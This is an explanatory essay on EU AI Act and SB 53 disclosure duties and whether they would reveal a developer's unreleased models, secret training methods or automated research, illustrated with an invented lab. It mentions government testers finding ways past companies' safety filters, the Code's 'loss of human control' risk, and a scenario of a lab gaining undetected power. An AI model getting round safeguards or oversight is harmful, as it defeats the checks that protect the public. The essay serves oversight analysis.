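# What Government Disclosure Rules Reveal About Hidden AI Capabilities and Methods

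## Hidden AI leads and the ways a government can learn of them

A hidden lead is an advantage in artificial intelligence (AI) that outsiders cannot see in a company's released products or published research. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google finish a model, the program behind a chatbot or coding assistant, some time before they offer it to customers, and they keep many of their methods secret. Governments have begun to require disclosures from these companies. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has been in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois start at the beginning of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. National safety institutes also test some models in confidence before release. The designers of these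 arrangements mostly had dangers in mind, so a government that wants to know how far ahead a company is has to rely on rules made for another purpose.

Outsiders know little about the models that companies use only in house. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the evaluation company Apollo Research, quote the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts: "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still listed this among its evidence gaps. It found that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, particularly those that never leave the company, but acknowledged that some secrecy is necessary to protect trade secrets.

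### Three things a company can hide

An internal model is one that only its developer's staff, and perhaps a few invited outsiders, can use. Most released models start out this way. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), and Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Other models may never be released. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, drew on three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. The assessment also mentioned an unreleased model from 2022, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

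An unpublished technique is one that a developer uses to train a model, prepare its data or run it, but has not made public. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the reason. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance but called that figure uncertain. The public cannot see what that assistance produced. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision by writing that naming the causes would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster," in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating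 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Readers cannot tell how much of the missing material concerned techniques, but that reason suggests a good deal of it did.

A company can also conceal how much of its research its own models do, known as AI R&D automation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that existing data, mainly benchmark scores, may not show the extent of this automation. They propose tracking measures such as the capital share of research spending and how researchers divide their time. The figures now public are less objective. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff with access to the company's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such self-reports deserve caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which experienced programmers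 thought AI was helping them while it slowed them by 19 percent on complex tasks, though with older tools. In October 2026 the group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

A company can have any one of these three leads without the other two. Suppose an invented laboratory, Larkfield, trains a model by publicly known methods on an unusually large number of chips, then withholds it for half a year of safety tests, during which its researchers hardly use it. The model is then Larkfield's only hidden lead. Or suppose Larkfield releases every model on the day it is ready, but has secretly found a way of selecting training data that halves the cost of training. Competitors could test the product thoroughly without learning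 why it cost so little to train, or what Larkfield will be able to afford next. Finally, both the model and the methods might be public while Larkfield uses half its chips to run thousands of copies of that model, which conduct experiments day and night. Testing the model would not expose this lead, since everyone already has the model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, allow for such cases by defining internally deployed models by the sensitive work they do, whether or not outsiders can use them too. They would have companies report, among other facts, the share of internal computing that goes to these models.

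### Training compute and legal thresholds

A law that aims only at the most advanced developers needs some way to pick them out. The usual one is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. For ordinary language models a rule of thumb gives

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. If Larkfield trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the sum is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the 10²⁵ at which the EU AI Act presumes a model capable enough to pose systemic risk, and below the 10²⁶ at which SB 53 counts it as a frontier model.

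Compute thresholds appeal to legislators for practical reasons. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists. Larger runs have also tended to produce more capable models, and they cost so much that a high threshold exempts small firms.

Training compute is only a proxy for capability, and it becomes less reliable as methods improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites projections that training methods will use computing power two to six times more efficiently each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need between 1.7 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ a year from now, which would put it below California's threshold with no loss of capability. Effective compute, which multiplies training compute by such efficiency gains, corrects for this, but a regulator can't calculate it without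 knowing about the methods. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each one, which adds nothing to its training compute. Some proposals therefore add financial thresholds. The framework behind Anthropic's draft federal bill, as described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

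### Why a state would want to know

One reason is theft, since a government that does not know what a company holds cannot judge whether its security is good enough. Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that a foreign rival who wants to be at the front of the field, rather than a few months behind, would have to steal models while they are still internal. Techniques are worth stealing too. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models.

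Advance knowledge also allows time to prepare. Delaney and Acharya call the time between a capability's first appearance inside a company and its release an "adaptation buffer." During this time, security firms, for example, could find and patch software flaws before attackers get the same tools. The state itself may sometimes act during this time too. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the US government, because of security concerns, asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and have access approved customer by customer.

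A hidden lead could also shift the balance of power between companies and states. Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which automated research advances so fast inside one company that the company gains, undetected, enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions. No one has observed this, but in such a scenario the hidden lead is itself the problem, even if no model ever malfunctions.

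Disclosure also carries risks. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for more openness but concedes that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against theft. Charnock and colleagues add that public news of a company shifting its computing power to internal use could push competitors to do the same. Both objections apply more to public disclosure than to confidential disclosure to a government, although government files can leak too.

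### What release used to reveal

Until recently, a government could learn most of what it needed by waiting for companies to release their models. Once a model is on sale, customers complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts this with internal use, which produces no such signals, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. Release showed what a model could do, but never how it was trained or how the company did its research. A model's capabilities were the main thing to know as long as people did nearly all the research and the best models went on sale within months.

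Both circumstances are now in doubt. A model that speeds up research is worth more to its owner if rivals cannot rent it. In an interview study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and only 20 percent expected public release. The sample is small, and participants also named the need for revenue, leaks, and a culture of boasting about capabilities as pressures in the other direction. More recently, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen unnamed sources who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and a debate inside both companies over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

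Delaney and colleagues think the delay before release had shortened by the time of GPT-5, which METR had access to for three weeks before launch, though they note that OpenAI's own testing may have lasted longer. But a delay of the same length hides more improvement when progress is faster. At the rate METR measured at Anthropic, withholding a model for six months would hide almost a year's worth of improvement at the earlier pace.

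### The channels

If a government can no longer learn enough from model releases, the simplest other source is what companies publish. Companies post safety frameworks and reports on new models, some because a law requires it and some by choice. For instance, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* disclosed in June 2026 that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Financial law can also force disclosure. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

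Companies send periodic confidential filings to an authority whether or not anything has happened. SB 53 requires one on the risks of internal use, normally every three months. Other documents are provided only when the authority asks for them, which Kwon and Casper see as circular. A proposed federal bill would let officials demand code, data and even the model itself, but they would first have to know which company to investigate, and they would see no sign of a purely internal system.

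Incident reports can be fast, since the rules that Delaney and colleagues review set deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. But they are required only when something goes wrong, so they won't reveal a lead that hasn't caused an accident.

Testing gives officials evidence independent of the company's own account. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave non-public versions of their safety filters to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and that government testers found several ways past the safeguards. This testing required the companies' permission. Whistleblowers do not need permission, and SB 53 protects some employees who report concerns. The employees who spoke to Mills took their concerns to a journalist.

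These channels reach different audiences. A published report informs the public and every government, including foreign ones, while one agency may learn things from a confidential filing that voters and other states never do. Charnock and colleagues favor dividing the material, with summaries for the public and the sensitive detail for regulators or trusted third parties. Information can also reach an outside assessor without reaching the government. When METR assessed Anthropic, METR's researchers saw evidence that an official could not learn from the published version.

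### Five conditions

Supporters of disclosure rules expect them to provide some of the information that model releases no longer do. Delaney and colleagues write that regular, detailed reports may be one of the few ways to catch the risks of internal use before they materialize. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes SB 53 as a system in which companies disclose the evidence behind their safety practices and government bodies check it. Disclosure will reveal a hidden lead only if five conditions all hold.

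1. The duty must cover the model. If it begins only at release, or above an amount of training compute that Larkfield stays under, Larkfield owes nothing.
2. It must ask for facts that show the lead. Larkfield could describe its security in full and leave out what the model can do, how it was made and how much research it carries out.
3. The information must arrive in time. A summary that reaches an official in the autumn may describe a model that Larkfield replaced in the summer.
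4. It must be true. Larkfield could lie, but it could also choose flattering tests or misjudge its own model, so someone has to check its statements against evidence that Larkfield alone did not select.
5. It must reach a state that can interpret it. The agency needs people who can tell an ordinary result from an alarming one, and it has to be an agency of the right government, since a filing in Sacramento does not by itself inform Washington, Brussels or London.

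## Whether EU law covers a model that is never released

In Europe, the first condition depends on the AI Act's distinction between models and systems. *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, on ai-act-law.eu, explains that a model is the trained program itself, while a system also includes the parts people need to use it, such as a user interface. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs in which EU legislators give their reasons before the binding articles begin.

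Officials are most likely to learn about a hidden lead through the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers must document how they trained such a model and, if it poses systemic risk, evaluate it and report serious incidents. The Act's rules for systems mainly ban certain practices, regulate high-risk uses and require some transparency, and they might not cover an assistant that writes experiment code for Larkfield's engineers. The main question is therefore whether the model rules apply to a model that its developer never releases. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary last updated in May 2026, calls this an open question but favors a reading under which the Act covers most internal use.

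### The definitions and the scope rule

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality," can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can become part of many other products. This definition, in Article 3(63), excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives a working test for generality: a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Larkfield's model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 360 times that threshold.

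Three more definitions concern the ways in which AI reaches its users:

- Placing on the market (Article 3(9)) means making a system or a general-purpose model available on the Union market for the first time.
- Making available on the market (Article 3(10)) means supplying a system or model for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge.
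- Putting into service (Article 3(11)) means supplying a system for first use directly to a deployer, or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose." A deployer is a person or organization that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

Under the Act, a company can place either a model or a system on the market, but it can put only a system into service. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which has the text as amended in July 2026, shows the same distinction in Article 2(1)(a), which sets the Act's scope. The Act applies to providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service in the Union, and to providers who place general-purpose models on the market there, wherever those providers are established. The definition of "provider" follows the same pattern, so on a plain reading a company that develops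 a model but never places it on the market is not that model's provider.

Article 2(1)(b) extends the Act to deployers in the Union, and Article 2(1)(c) extends it to foreign providers and deployers if someone uses their system's output in the Union. Both provisions mention only AI systems, not models.

### The argument for coverage

Pistillo's main argument gets around the missing words in four steps.

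1. A company that puts a model to work internally builds it into a system.
2. When the company makes that system available to its own staff in the Union, it supplies the system for its own use and so puts it into service.
3. When a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the law treats the model as if the provider had placed it on the market.
4. The model rules therefore apply, as they would after a public release.

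The first step is a fairly safe factual claim. To automate research, a model needs access to code, computing power and other tools, and a company gives it that access by building a system around it. Pistillo adds that companies usually do this before a public release, which would leave few useful internal models outside the Act.

For the second step, Pistillo has to interpret "supply," which the Act does not define. He takes it to mean making available, as other EU product rules do, and points out that the definition of an AI system does not distinguish between employees and customers. The phrase "for own use" supports this reading, because it would have little purpose if only supply to others counted. He is less sure what a court would require for use to count as "in the Union."

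The third step comes almost word for word from Recital 97, but it is the most open to legal challenge. Pistillo cites a 1989 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that a recital may cast light on the interpretation of a rule. He also cites later judgments against letting a recital depart from the articles, and uses them to reject a broad research exemption that Recital 109 might otherwise support. An opponent could use those later judgments to argue that Recital 97 cannot make the Act apply to companies for putting models into service, because Article 2(1)(a) does not. His best answer is probably that the recital only clarifies what counts as placing a model on the market. But under the recital, the model obligations should "continue" to apply once the model is part of a system, and that word may mean that the drafters were thinking of models already subject to them.

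Pistillo also considers a broader argument that does not rely on the recital. If "commercial activity" includes a company's use of a product in its own business, as it does in an EU regulation on goods linked to deforestation, then a company could place a model on the market by giving it to its own employees. He finds this argument less persuasive because it stretches the natural meaning of the phrase and would leave hardly any difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

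A last argument is that the Act would be inconsistent if it covered internal systems but not internal general-purpose models or the systems built on them. It would then apply to a company's narrow tools and exempt its most capable ones. Pistillo considers this hard to reconcile with an Act that attributes systemic risk to general-purpose models. He acknowledges that legislators may have accepted narrower coverage, since other commentators describe the model rules as a lighter version of the system rules. Kwon and Casper also rely on Recital 97, but note that key boundaries remain untested.

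### Research, development and science

The strongest textual objection to coverage rests on the Act's exemptions for research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on a model or system before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 3(63) likewise excludes models used for research or development before they are placed on the market. An opponent can argue that a model never placed on the market remains in the research and development stage, however much the company uses it.

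Pistillo answers that Article 2(8) exempts work on a model but not work done with it. Larkfield may plan, train and test its model without coming under the Act, but once its staff use the finished system for their daily work, Larkfield has put it into service and the exemption ends. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 25 No application to scientific research and development* supports this, because the exemption for product-oriented research also lasts only until the company puts the system into service or places it on the market. It is still uncertain exactly which activities before that point Article 2(8) exempts.

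His answer is weaker against Article 3(63), which ends the exclusion only when a model is placed on the market and does not mention putting into service. He again has to rely on Recital 97 to treat internal use as placing a model on the market. The recital also narrows the exclusion to models that developers use for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A model that also helped Larkfield's lawyers with contracts would then fall outside the exclusion. But the article does not include the word "sole", so a company could rely on the article's broader exclusion.

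Article 2(6) contains a separate exemption for systems and models that a company has "specifically developed" for scientific research and puts into service for that "sole purpose." It can last indefinitely because it applies even after a company starts using the system. Pistillo thinks the exemption is much narrower than AI research in general, because he reads "specifically" and "sole" as requiring a model that the company built for science and uses for nothing else. According to the end of Recital 25, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, any other system that may be used for research should remain subject to the Act. If the exemption did cover AI research in general, a company could keep its best research model under it.

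The meaning of "scientific" is still unsettled. Recital 25 contrasts scientific with product-oriented research, so Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research aims to develop a product and can extend to full-scale production. He derives two criteria, scale and purpose. By these criteria, training a small model with a deliberate fault to study that fault would be scientific. So would much of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal computations produce its answers. Finding ways to use the company's chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

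Neither criterion is firm. Pistillo notes that the Large Hadron Collider is science on a vast scale, and that scientific research under EU data protection law includes technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is also hard to apply. If a model develops a new learning method as an experiment and the company later uses it to train its products, a court would have to decide whether that research was scientific or product-oriented. He also leaves open what happens when a company builds a special research system around an ordinary general-purpose model, since Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models.

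Other writers also find the Act's boundaries unclear. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), a paper for machine-learning researchers, argues that the Act applies in many more cases than they realize. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) lists the development phase, the Act's reach outside the EU and the limits of the research exemption among the things companies were unsure about before the model rules took effect.

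### Purely internal processes

The passage in Recital 97 that is hardest to reconcile with the coverage argument comes directly after the sentence Pistillo relies on. Under this passage, the model obligations should "in any case not apply" to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, and if that use does not affect the rights of natural persons. Pistillo quotes this exception only in a footnote.

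The Commission has since adopted the same test in reverse in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, two weeks before the model rules took effect. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* reproduces the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market. Most are ordinary forms of release, such as an interface for programmers, a download or a chatbot on a website. The last is the use of a model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties or that affect people's rights in the Union. Pistillo cites this example to support his broader reading of market placement, but he quotes only "used for internal processes" and leaves out the conditions. The full example shows only that the Commission accepts some purely internal use as market placement.

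Under the two conditions, coverage depends on what the company does with the model. If Larkfield's engineers use it to keep a customer chatbot running, the process may well be essential to a service. If the personnel department uses it to screen job applicants in Paris, the use affects people's rights. If researchers use it only to design experiments for models that may not reach customers for years, if ever, Larkfield could plausibly claim the exception. Officials could not tell whether the model rules apply without knowing how Larkfield uses the model, and only Larkfield has that information.

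The next sentence of the recital may remove the exception for internal processes for the most capable models. Under that sentence, models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations under this Regulation" because of their potentially significant negative effects. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to be in this group. The sentence's position right after the exception supports reading it as an override. But "relevant" could also limit it to duties that already apply, which would leave a model outside the Act if its developer never placed it on the market. "Always" would still have a use on this reading, since developers of systemic-risk models also lose the relief that the Act gives to open-source models.

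The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) does not settle whether the law covers an unreleased model. It refers to a model's "reach" and to harm that can spread "across the value chain," which suggests a product with customers. But it also includes foreseeable harm to public safety, and Recital 110, as Pistillo notes, mentions risks from models that train other models. A model used only by researchers could create such a risk.

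The Commission stresses that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines still matter because the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) observes that the Commission had promised to clarify how the obligations apply during development, before a model is placed on the market, but that the guidelines contain no significant explanation.

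### Models on their way to release

Pistillo warns against confusing a model that is never released with one that its developer intends to sell in the Union later. Once the Act covers a model, its developer must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout the model's life, including during development before release. The Commission also requires notice within two weeks after a model meets the 10²⁵ threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it.

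This issue arose in practice with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used internally before announcing it. According to the EU AI Act Newsletter, a commentator named Farrell argued that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had a legal basis to seek some oversight of Mythos if Anthropic planned to deploy it on the EU market. On this reading, early oversight depends on the company's plans, which outsiders may not know and which the company can change.

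### Three cases

The disagreements are easier to judge with examples. Suppose an American laboratory called Larkfield has a hidden model above the systemic-risk threshold and no plans to release it anywhere.

In the first case, Larkfield runs the model in California, only its American staff use it, and neither the model's output nor any product made with its help reaches the Union. The Act does not apply because Larkfield has not placed anything on the Union market or put a system into service for its own use in the Union, and it has no deployer there. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) takes the same territorial view, applying the model rules to providers who place models on the Union market, wherever those providers are based. Orrick points out that the final guidelines tie every example to that market. Pistillo's reading does not change the outcome,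 since his argument also begins with use in the Union. This is the only one of the three cases with a settled answer for the hidden model.

Article 2(1)(c) of the Act could apply if the Californian staff sent the system's research results to colleagues in Dublin who used them, because the system's output would then be used in the Union. Pistillo gives almost exactly this example. But Article 2(1)(c) concerns systems, so it would not by itself require Larkfield to document or evaluate the model.

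In the second case, Larkfield has an office in Dublin, where thirty engineers use the model through an internal coding assistant. The assistant is a system, and the engineers use it for their work in the Union, so Larkfield, or its Irish subsidiary if it has one, looks like a deployer under Article 2(1)(b). There is also a good argument that Larkfield has put the assistant into service for its own use, though the company could object that it first did so in California, where the servers remain. The rules for systems probably apply, to the extent that they require anything of a coding assistant.

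It is unsettled whether the model rules also apply. Larkfield could not easily rely on Article 2(6), because it did not develop its general-purpose model specifically for science and its engineers are working on future products. It could rely on the exception for purely internal processes, but the Commission could cite the adjoining sentence of the same recital, which says that a model with systemic risk is always subject to the rules. The Commission's position seems somewhat stronger for a model above the threshold, because it gives "always" a natural meaning. However, the Commission would first have to persuade the Court that internal use can count as placing a model on the market.

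Even a victory for the Commission might not last long in practice. Larkfield could withdraw the Dublin engineers' access and return to the first case for any later model. It would lose the benefit of those thirty people using the model, but it might accept that loss if the alternative were to document its most valuable secret for a regulator.

In the third case, Larkfield has no staff in the Union but sells a smaller model there. Larkfield used the hidden model to write much of the smaller model's training material and to grade its answers during training. The smaller model is a general-purpose model on the Union market, so the model rules cover it. If its own training took less than 10²⁵ operations, the Act would not presume that it poses systemic risk, although the Commission could still designate it.

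The hidden model's legal status depends on whether training the smaller one was an internal process "essential for providing a product or service to third parties." Larkfield's customers could not have bought this product without that process. The Commission could add that the exception would be worth little if a company could keep its most powerful model hidden by selling only what that model had helped to make. Larkfield could reply that, because the smaller model runs without the hidden one, the hidden model was essential for *developing* the product but not for *providing* it. It could also argue that a process is not essential if the company could have trained a similar model by other means, only more slowly or at greater cost.

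Larkfield also has a territorial defense, because it used the hidden model only in California and the Act counts a model as placed on the market only if a company makes it available on the Union market. The Commission would have to argue that a process abroad meets that requirement when it serves a product sold in the Union. The guidelines give no example of a hidden model that trains a marketed one, so coverage in this case is an inference from the Commission's test, not its stated position.

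Even if a court held that the Act does not cover the hidden model, Larkfield would still have to document the training of the smaller model, and that record could lead officials to the hidden one.

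## What the EU's AI Office can find out

Suppose Larkfield plans to sell its model in the EU, so the model rules apply. The AI Office will receive a few documents without asking and can demand many others. The early documents contain little about the model, and Larkfield will submit most of the detailed ones only at release or on request.

### Notice of a large training run

Larkfield would first have to notify the Commission within two weeks under Article 52. *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, on ai-act-law.eu, says the two weeks can start before the model meets the condition for systemic risk, once "it becomes known that it will be met." A model meets the condition if its capabilities at least match those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

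Notice normally falls due before training ends, and often before it starts, because a company plans a run of this size and reserves the chips in advance. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, by the European Commission, likewise says that providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. A company that claimed it could not predict the size of its run would gain little time. Larkfield's run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations passes the threshold after 28 percent of the work. If the run takes 90 days at a constant speed, that happens on day 25, and the notice is due by day 39.

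The notice can be short. It must show that the model meets the condition, which for most companies means giving an estimate of training compute. Larkfield would not have to describe its methods or say what it expects the model to do. It might choose to say more if it wanted to avoid the extra duties, since the European Commission's *Article 52* page explains that a provider can argue against the classification when it gives notice.

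If every company complies, officials learn from these notices who is training very large models, months before the public hears of them. The notices are a less reliable guide to capability, because a developer with more efficient methods could match the best models while staying below the threshold. Article 52 would still require notice, but only the developer could know that its model had reached that level. The Commission can designate a model without notice if it learns of the model another way, but this power is of little use if the developer keeps the model well hidden.

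### Documentation that waits for a request

Article 53 requires much more detail, but the company keeps it on file. According to the text on Better Regulation, a provider must document how it trained and tested its model and the results of its evaluation, "for the purpose of providing it, upon request," to the AI Office and national authorities. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) lists the minimum contents the Act requires, starting with the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture and number of parameters, and adjusts the level of detail to the model's size and risk profile.

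The Model Documentation Form turns these requirements into fields. It belongs to the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance that independent experts wrote and that the Commission published in July 2025. The fields most relevant to a hidden lead, as they appear in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), are these:

| Field | What the company records for the AI Office |
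|---|---|
| Architecture | A general description, in about 20 words |
| Design of the model | Key specifications, with reasons and assumptions, in about 100 words |
| Size | The number of parameters, to two significant figures |
| Training process | The main stages, techniques and design choices, and what the training optimizes for, in about 400 words |
| Decision rationale | How and why the company made its key choices in training, in about 200 words |
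| Training data | Types, sources and quantity, and how the company obtained, selected and processed the data |
| Time and hardware | Days of training, and days of chip use for each type of chip |
| Training compute | The number of operations, to two significant figures, and how the company measured it |
| Energy | Megawatt-hours used for training |
| Parent models | Any marketed models that the company modified to produce this one |

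The AI Office gets this information only if it asks. It must state its legal basis and purpose, and request only the items strictly necessary for its tasks at that moment. Signatories of the Code promise to have the documentation ready when they place the model on the market, so a finished file may not exist while the model is still internal. National authorities see less than the AI Office. For example, they would learn only the order of magnitude of Larkfield's training compute.

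The numbers are more useful than the descriptions because officials could check them against each other. They could multiply 6 by the numbers of parameters and tokens and compare the result with the compute that Larkfield reports. They could also check the reported compute against the hardware. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ in a day, so 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations should take roughly a million chip-days. A large discrepancy would need an explanation, although all these numbers come from Larkfield.

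Officials might also compare compute with test results and infer that a company has an unpublished technique. If Larkfield's model does as well as a competitor's model that took twice as much compute, Larkfield has probably found a more efficient method. Officials could not tell from the comparison whether the gain came from better data, a new architecture or help from another model.

The written descriptions may not tell officials either. The form's sample entry for the training process describes a model that starts from random weights, learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, and is then trained on human preferences. That would fit a great many language models. Larkfield's secret way of selecting data does belong in one of the fields, where the company describes in about 300 words how it obtained and selected its data. Whether officials learned the secret would depend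 on how general a description they accepted. The lengths are only recommendations, and the office can request additional information.

A hidden model that helped to train a released one could also appear in this file. Larkfield would not have to list it as a parent model, since that field covers only modified versions of models already on the market. But the data field also includes models that a company used to generate synthetic data, meaning machine-written training material. This field is where officials would be most likely to find the hidden model in the earlier example, which wrote much of a smaller model's training material. A company could more easily leave out a hidden model that it used only to grade answers or to design the training run.

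For models with systemic risk, the Code adds a second file, again available on request. It contains detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, the systems built around the model, and the company's evaluations and safety measures. The Code does not call for a similarly detailed account of the training method.

### The Framework

The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it promise to send the AI Office several documents without being asked. One is the Safety and Security Framework, a general plan for assessing and reducing systemic risks. The Code names four such risks that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

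For each of these four risks, a company sets tiers, or levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. Unreleased models count, so an honest estimate could warn officials about an internal model before it exists. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. The estimate covers only dangerous capabilities, so a lead in a harmless field would not affect it.

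Under the Code, the AI Office can receive a company's Framework months before it receives any description of the model. Say Larkfield decides on its training run on March 1, begins training in April, and releases the model on January 1. Its notice to the Commission is due by March 15. Larkfield then has four weeks to confirm its Framework and five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The office would have the notice and the Framework by about April 20, but the report on the model isn't due until January 1. For more than eight months, the office could have only a compute figure and a general plan while Larkfield's engineers were already working with the model.

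Signatories promise to run lighter tests at set points during development, and they must keep records of their evaluations for the office. An official who learned of the run from the notice could ask for those results. The Code does not require the company to send them earlier on its own initiative.

### The Model Report

The Safety and Security Model Report is the fullest account that the AI Office receives without having to request it. It contains the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, all relevant test results, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators.

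Measure 7.1 of the Code requires two descriptions that are directly relevant to hidden leads. The company must explain at a high level how it developed the model, including its training method and data, and how these differ from those of the other models it sells. It must also describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models." If thousands of copies of Larkfield's model had run experiments before release, Larkfield would have to mention that.

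The company would not have to say how much work its copies of the model did. The Code has no field for the number of copies, the share of internal computing they used, or how much faster the research went. It might be enough to state that researchers use the model to write code and plan experiments, which would be true both of a company that saved a few hours a week and of one that had automated most of its research. The measures that Charnock and colleagues and Chan and colleagues propose would distinguish these companies, but the AI Office would have to ask for those numbers.

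Under Measure 7.3, the report also contains an outline of the techniques and resources, including other AI models, that the company intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months. The company also describes how future versions and "more advanced models" may differ in capability from its current ones. A strong internal model might appear here even though it has no Model Report of its own. But the outline can be brief, and the Code acknowledges that such plans may change.

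Measure 7.5 comes closest to requiring a company to disclose an unpublished technique. Companies must report whatever the AI Office needs to understand material changes in the "systemic risk landscape." Examples include training methods that make it easier to spread a run over many sites, and a summary of any new architecture that materially improves on the state of the art in efficiency or capability. The examples also include newly found scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources put into it, if they suggest new ways to improve capabilities.

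Larkfield could argue that its data-selection method is not on the list and makes the model cheaper to train, not more dangerous. Officials could answer that the list is only illustrative, and that halving the cost of training changes the risks because more developers can reach dangerous capabilities. The officials seem to have the better argument, because the Code tells signatories to interpret its measures in light of their purpose. But they could make that argument only if they already suspected the method existed.

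Companies should give the AI Office the full report by the day they release the model. A company that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must cover the reasons for proceeding and the material under Measure 7.5, but it need not describe how the company developed and used the model. Companies may redact the report only where national security laws that bind them require it. If the US government classified part of what an American company knew about its model, the Office might therefore receive a report with gaps. The published summary can also leave out sensitive commercial information, so the public sees less than the Office does.

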